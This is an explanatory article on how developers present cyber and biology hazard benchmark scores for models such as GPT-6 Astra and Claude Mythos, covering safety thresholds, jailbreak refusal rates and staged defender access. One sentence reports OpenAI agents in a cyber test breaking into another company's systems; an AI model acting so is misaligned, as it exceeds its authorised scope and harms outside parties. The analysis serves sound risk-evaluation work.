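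## Why is the same score reported both as an achievement and as a warning?

Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is useful to people who repair software as well as to people who break into it. Developers therefore report the same high cyber score both as a reason for customers to buy the model and as a warning to regulators and the public about what someone could do with it.

### One cyber score in two documents

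OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state of the art in cybersecurity and lists its 100% score on a test called ExploitBench alongside its results in mathematics. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had cited the same score as part of the evidence that Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

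The announcement's cybersecurity section also gives the Critical rating, so OpenAI didn't hide the warning from customers. But in its tables, five of the six rows on alignment carry the note "lower is better", while the cybersecurity rows have no note about direction, so most readers will assume that higher is better.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
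| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Do the same with recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in many kinds of software into attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

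The 100% score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because a model gets five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and needs only one to succeed. It earns full marks for a flaw if it runs code of its choice on the target in any attempt. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would still be expected to get full marks on about 97% of the flaws.

Some of the flaws may also have appeared in Astra's training data. OpenAI warns in its system card that the result "may be artificially inflated" for this reason. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used it to break in. The announcement gives the 100% score in its opening paragraph but doesn't mention the possible inflation until further down.

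OpenAI built the version with recent flaws to get around this problem. Astra's 39% on that version is better evidence of skill, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol overstates Astra's lead. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns held Sol to 5.5%, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With the higher figure, Astra's score is about three and a half times Sol's instead of seven times.

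Most of these tests start from known flaws, whereas the Critical level concerns unknown ones. The stronger evidence comes from trials in which Astra attacked current software while OpenAI's experts supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, it found several unknown flaws and gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

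An outside test gave a more limited result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and neither model solved a challenge in the hardest group. Astra also developed an attack on a common browser, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off.

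These findings may be compatible, because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at its highest effort setting, and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't check this, because both companies withhold details of the targets to protect systems that may still have the flaws. OpenAI's public account describes successful attacks on only one browser and one operating system, while its definition of Critical requires "many" systems. The rating therefore depends on expert judgement as well as scores.

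Most customers can't use the skill that OpenAI presents as an achievement. OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the public product's safeguards, which block requests for working demonstrations of an attack. With standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of such requests, according to the system card. The competitors' figures have the same problem. The ExploitGym score listed under Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Claude Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

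### Different biology tests for different readers

OpenAI reported the same cybersecurity score to both audiences, but for biology it reported results from different tests. The announcement describes Astra as "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health" and lists scores including 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, compared with 59.9% and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported this as "new marks" in biology and other sciences.

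The system card includes the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Astra scored far above the human experts, and says that OpenAI treats Astra as High risk in biology. The announcement omits both, so a customer who read only the announcement would learn that Astra is good at biology but not why that worries OpenAI.

The two documents also treat refusals differently. The announcement leaves Anthropic's Claude Fable models out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because they refuse most of the questions, so their caution appears as blank cells. The system card's upper estimates count refusals as correct, so a model that refuses more can get a higher hazard score without knowing more. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to the model's safety training.

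Even an explicit label such as "lower is better" can mislead readers about risk. One test in the system card has models predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, and measures the error in their predictions. OpenAI labels it "lower is better", but a lower score indicates a more capable and therefore more hazardous model. Astra scored 13.13, and a score of 9.40 would have reached the threshold for the Critical level. In the announcement's alignment table, which uses the same label, a lower score indicates a safer model.

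Other developers also mix the language of achievement and warning. In its safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the "strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released", a phrase that would also suit an advertisement. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* combines benchmark results with a warning that people could misuse models this capable for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

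### How outsiders misread hazard scores

Readers who see a hazard score outside the safety document have even less information to interpret it. LLM Stats' *WMDP*, a page on a public leaderboard, states that xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking "leads" with 84.0%. The same page describes WMDP as a measure of how much a model could help people make and use weapons of mass destruction. By that description, the top-scoring model is the most dangerous one on the list.

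The page lists only xAI's model, so it would rank first with any score. xAI supplied the figure, and nobody has verified it. The page doesn't specify which of WMDP's three parts the score covers, and it shows the model's price beside the score, as a buyer's guide would.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 both scored over 70% on WMDP and answered every question. The scores suggest that neither developer had removed much of the knowledge WMDP tests. LayerLens, a company that evaluates AI models, correctly treats high scores as a warning in its *Benchmark Spotlight*, but wrongly concludes that the two models "lack proper guardrails". WMDP leaves out the most dangerous questions, so a model can reasonably answer the rest and still refuse to help with a weapon.

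WMDP reveals little about a model's guardrails. OpenAI's system card gives the same WMDP accuracy, 84.8% on 400 questions, for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. But on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol's. To learn about guardrails, LayerLens would have had to make harmful requests and count the refusals.

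A label can also exaggerate the danger. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous AI abilities, uses scores on the Virology Capabilities Test to measure risk on its page *Biological weapons development*. The page's title makes it clear that a higher score is bad news, but the test covers laboratory troubleshooting, which is only one part of developing a weapon.

### When a score creates a duty

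A hazard score gives a developer reason to act when it reaches a threshold in the developer's safety policy. Anterola and colleagues report that, of the twelve published policies METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds, nine say when the developer would halt deployment, and eight say when it would halt development. Governments are also starting to legislate. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to address risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

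The Critical rating shows what such a duty can involve. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model at this level even while only its own staff are using it. OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. It also delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the model's resistance to misuse. On its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A two-week pause in some training had a different cause, an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into another company's systems.)

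Whether a score obliges a company to act depends on the company. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much additional harm it could lead to. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic still tests cyber skill, but it never set a threshold and dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. If one company adopts a less strict threshold, its competitors come under pressure to do the same.

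Thresholds also give developers conflicting incentives. A high score attracts customers, but it can bring delays, expensive safeguards and attention from regulators. A developer might want to advertise its scores on easy tests but assess safety with tests that are likely to miss dangerous capabilities.

There is some evidence of the first incentive. OpenAI opened its announcement with the 100% score that its own researchers think may be inflated, instead of the 39% from the newer test. It also put Sol's artificially low 5.5% in the table and the explanation in a footnote. OpenAI disclosed both problems, so this is evidence of favourable presentation, not of invented results.

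The evidence that developers deliberately understate their models' dangerous abilities is weak. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, thezvi suggests that Opus 5 is less capable at cyber offence and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If so, Anthropic made the model less dangerous, as a risk threshold should encourage, rather than hiding what it could do. MCNAIR, in an outside review of how Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, notes that the newest automated test for the higher risk level dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released an earlier model. Old tests may miss new abilities, but a gap of a few months doesn't prove that Anthropic made its testing weak on purpose.

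Neither example shows that a developer deliberately lowered a hazard score. Outsiders would find such manipulation hard to detect because companies often rely on private tests. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, so that a company couldn't gain by choosing its own test.

Some of OpenAI's practices work against the incentive to score low. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which pushes its biology scores up towards the thresholds. In an earlier post on cyber defence, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as if each new model could reach the High level. If it prepares the safeguards anyway, it has less to gain from a low score.

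A danger rating can also help sell a model, because customers may take "too dangerous to release" as a sign of quality. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too risky to release publicly, then launched Claude Fable 5, which is based on it, as a leading tool for drug discovery. So a developer's willingness to publish a warning doesn't always show that it acted against its own interests.

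### Should developers publicise the skill?

Those who celebrate rising cyber scores can point to real benefits. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in widely used software. During Irregular's tests, Astra found a flaw in a common database system that would have let an attacker run commands on the server. Irregular is reporting its findings to the people who can fix them. There are similar benefits in biology, where Anthropic says its models are speeding up the development of new therapies.

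Defenders need much of the same skill as attackers because they have to know which flaws matter. A large program may have hundreds of suspected flaws, and a working demonstration shows that someone can exploit a particular one. The defender can then repair that flaw first and test whether the repair works. An attacker could use the same demonstration to break in.

The objection to publicising the skill is that attackers can use a high score to choose which model to try. This is a serious concern for a model with published weights, because users can remove its safeguards. It matters less for Astra, because the public version refuses nearly all such requests and attackers can learn a lot about a model by using it. Attackers also learn much less from a score than from the method behind it. OpenAI and Irregular published their results without the details needed to repeat the attacks.

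Secrecy would also leave defenders and governments unprepared. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, almost four weeks before the launch, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It gave transparency towards the public and the security community as the reason for saying so. Four weeks may not be long enough to find and repair important flaws, especially for organisations that are slow to update their software. But the case for publishing the rating and withholding the methods is stronger than the case for silence, which would give defenders no time to prepare.

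### Giving defenders access first

Staged access is meant to give defenders the skill before attackers can get it. OpenAI's programme for defenders has a level called Daybreak Blue, which loosens some of Astra's safeguards for people and organisations that OpenAI has vetted. The system card compares what Astra completes at each level.

| Request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
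| Attack a system as an authorised test | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue still has limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

Anthropic also gives different users different levels of access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passes riskier questions to a weaker model, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers can use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Security teams and life-science researchers can apply for access to the advanced abilities through verification programmes.

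Anterola and colleagues offer a simple way to think about the effect on risk. They multiply the harm that people would do with a model if it were open to the public by an exposure factor *s*:

expected harm under restricted access = *s* × expected harm under public access.

Public access through a company's servers has an *s* of 1, restricted access has a lower value, and published weights can have a higher one. Suppose a model would cause $100 million of additional harm a year under public access. If vetting brought *s* down to 0.1, the additional harm would fall to $10 million, and if publishing the weights raised *s* to 3, it would rise to $300 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of *s*. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on this point.

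Vetting can fail if an attacker takes over a trusted user's account, a threat OpenAI plans for and tries to prevent by requiring stronger account security. Honest users also lose help they need. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and pharmaphorum reports that AI researchers objected when they learned that Fable 5 would divert questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Staged access reduces this problem only if legitimate users can get through the vetting quickly.

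### What to state beside the number

Readers could avoid most of these mistakes if a hazard score came with five pieces of information. The table lists them for two of Astra's results.

| Information | 100% on ExploitBench | 55.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Higher means more skill at attack, which defenders can also use | Higher means more potential for harm |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Refusal training on; the score is 63.1% if refusals count as correct |
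| Elicitation | Five attempts at each flaw; some flaws may be familiar from training | Treated by OpenAI as a lower bound on ability |
| Human reference point | None given | Average of 22.1% for 36 virologists |
| Intended use | Part of the evidence for the Critical rating | Deciding whether OpenAI can rule out meaningful help to novices |

The entry on safeguards has to be exact. The announcement says Astra's ExploitBench result came from a test without production safeguards, while a note in *Path to Astra* says the results shown there reflect Daybreak Blue access. Daybreak Blue keeps some safeguards, so these may be different set-ups, and a reader can't tell which one applies to the 100% score.

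Elicitation can change a score considerably. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 68.7% with four. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts a model had can't tell which figure to compare with another model's score or with a threshold.

A human baseline is most useful when people took the same test under stated conditions, as the virologists did. For cyber tests, it would help to know how long a skilled professional needs for the same task, since an attack that takes a model 12 hours shows more skill if an expert needs a year than if an expert needs a day.

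The statement of intended use should also name a use that the score doesn't support. For WMDP, it could specify that the test screens for hazardous knowledge and doesn't measure a product's quality or the strength of its guardrails. That would correct how both LLM Stats and LayerLens present the score.
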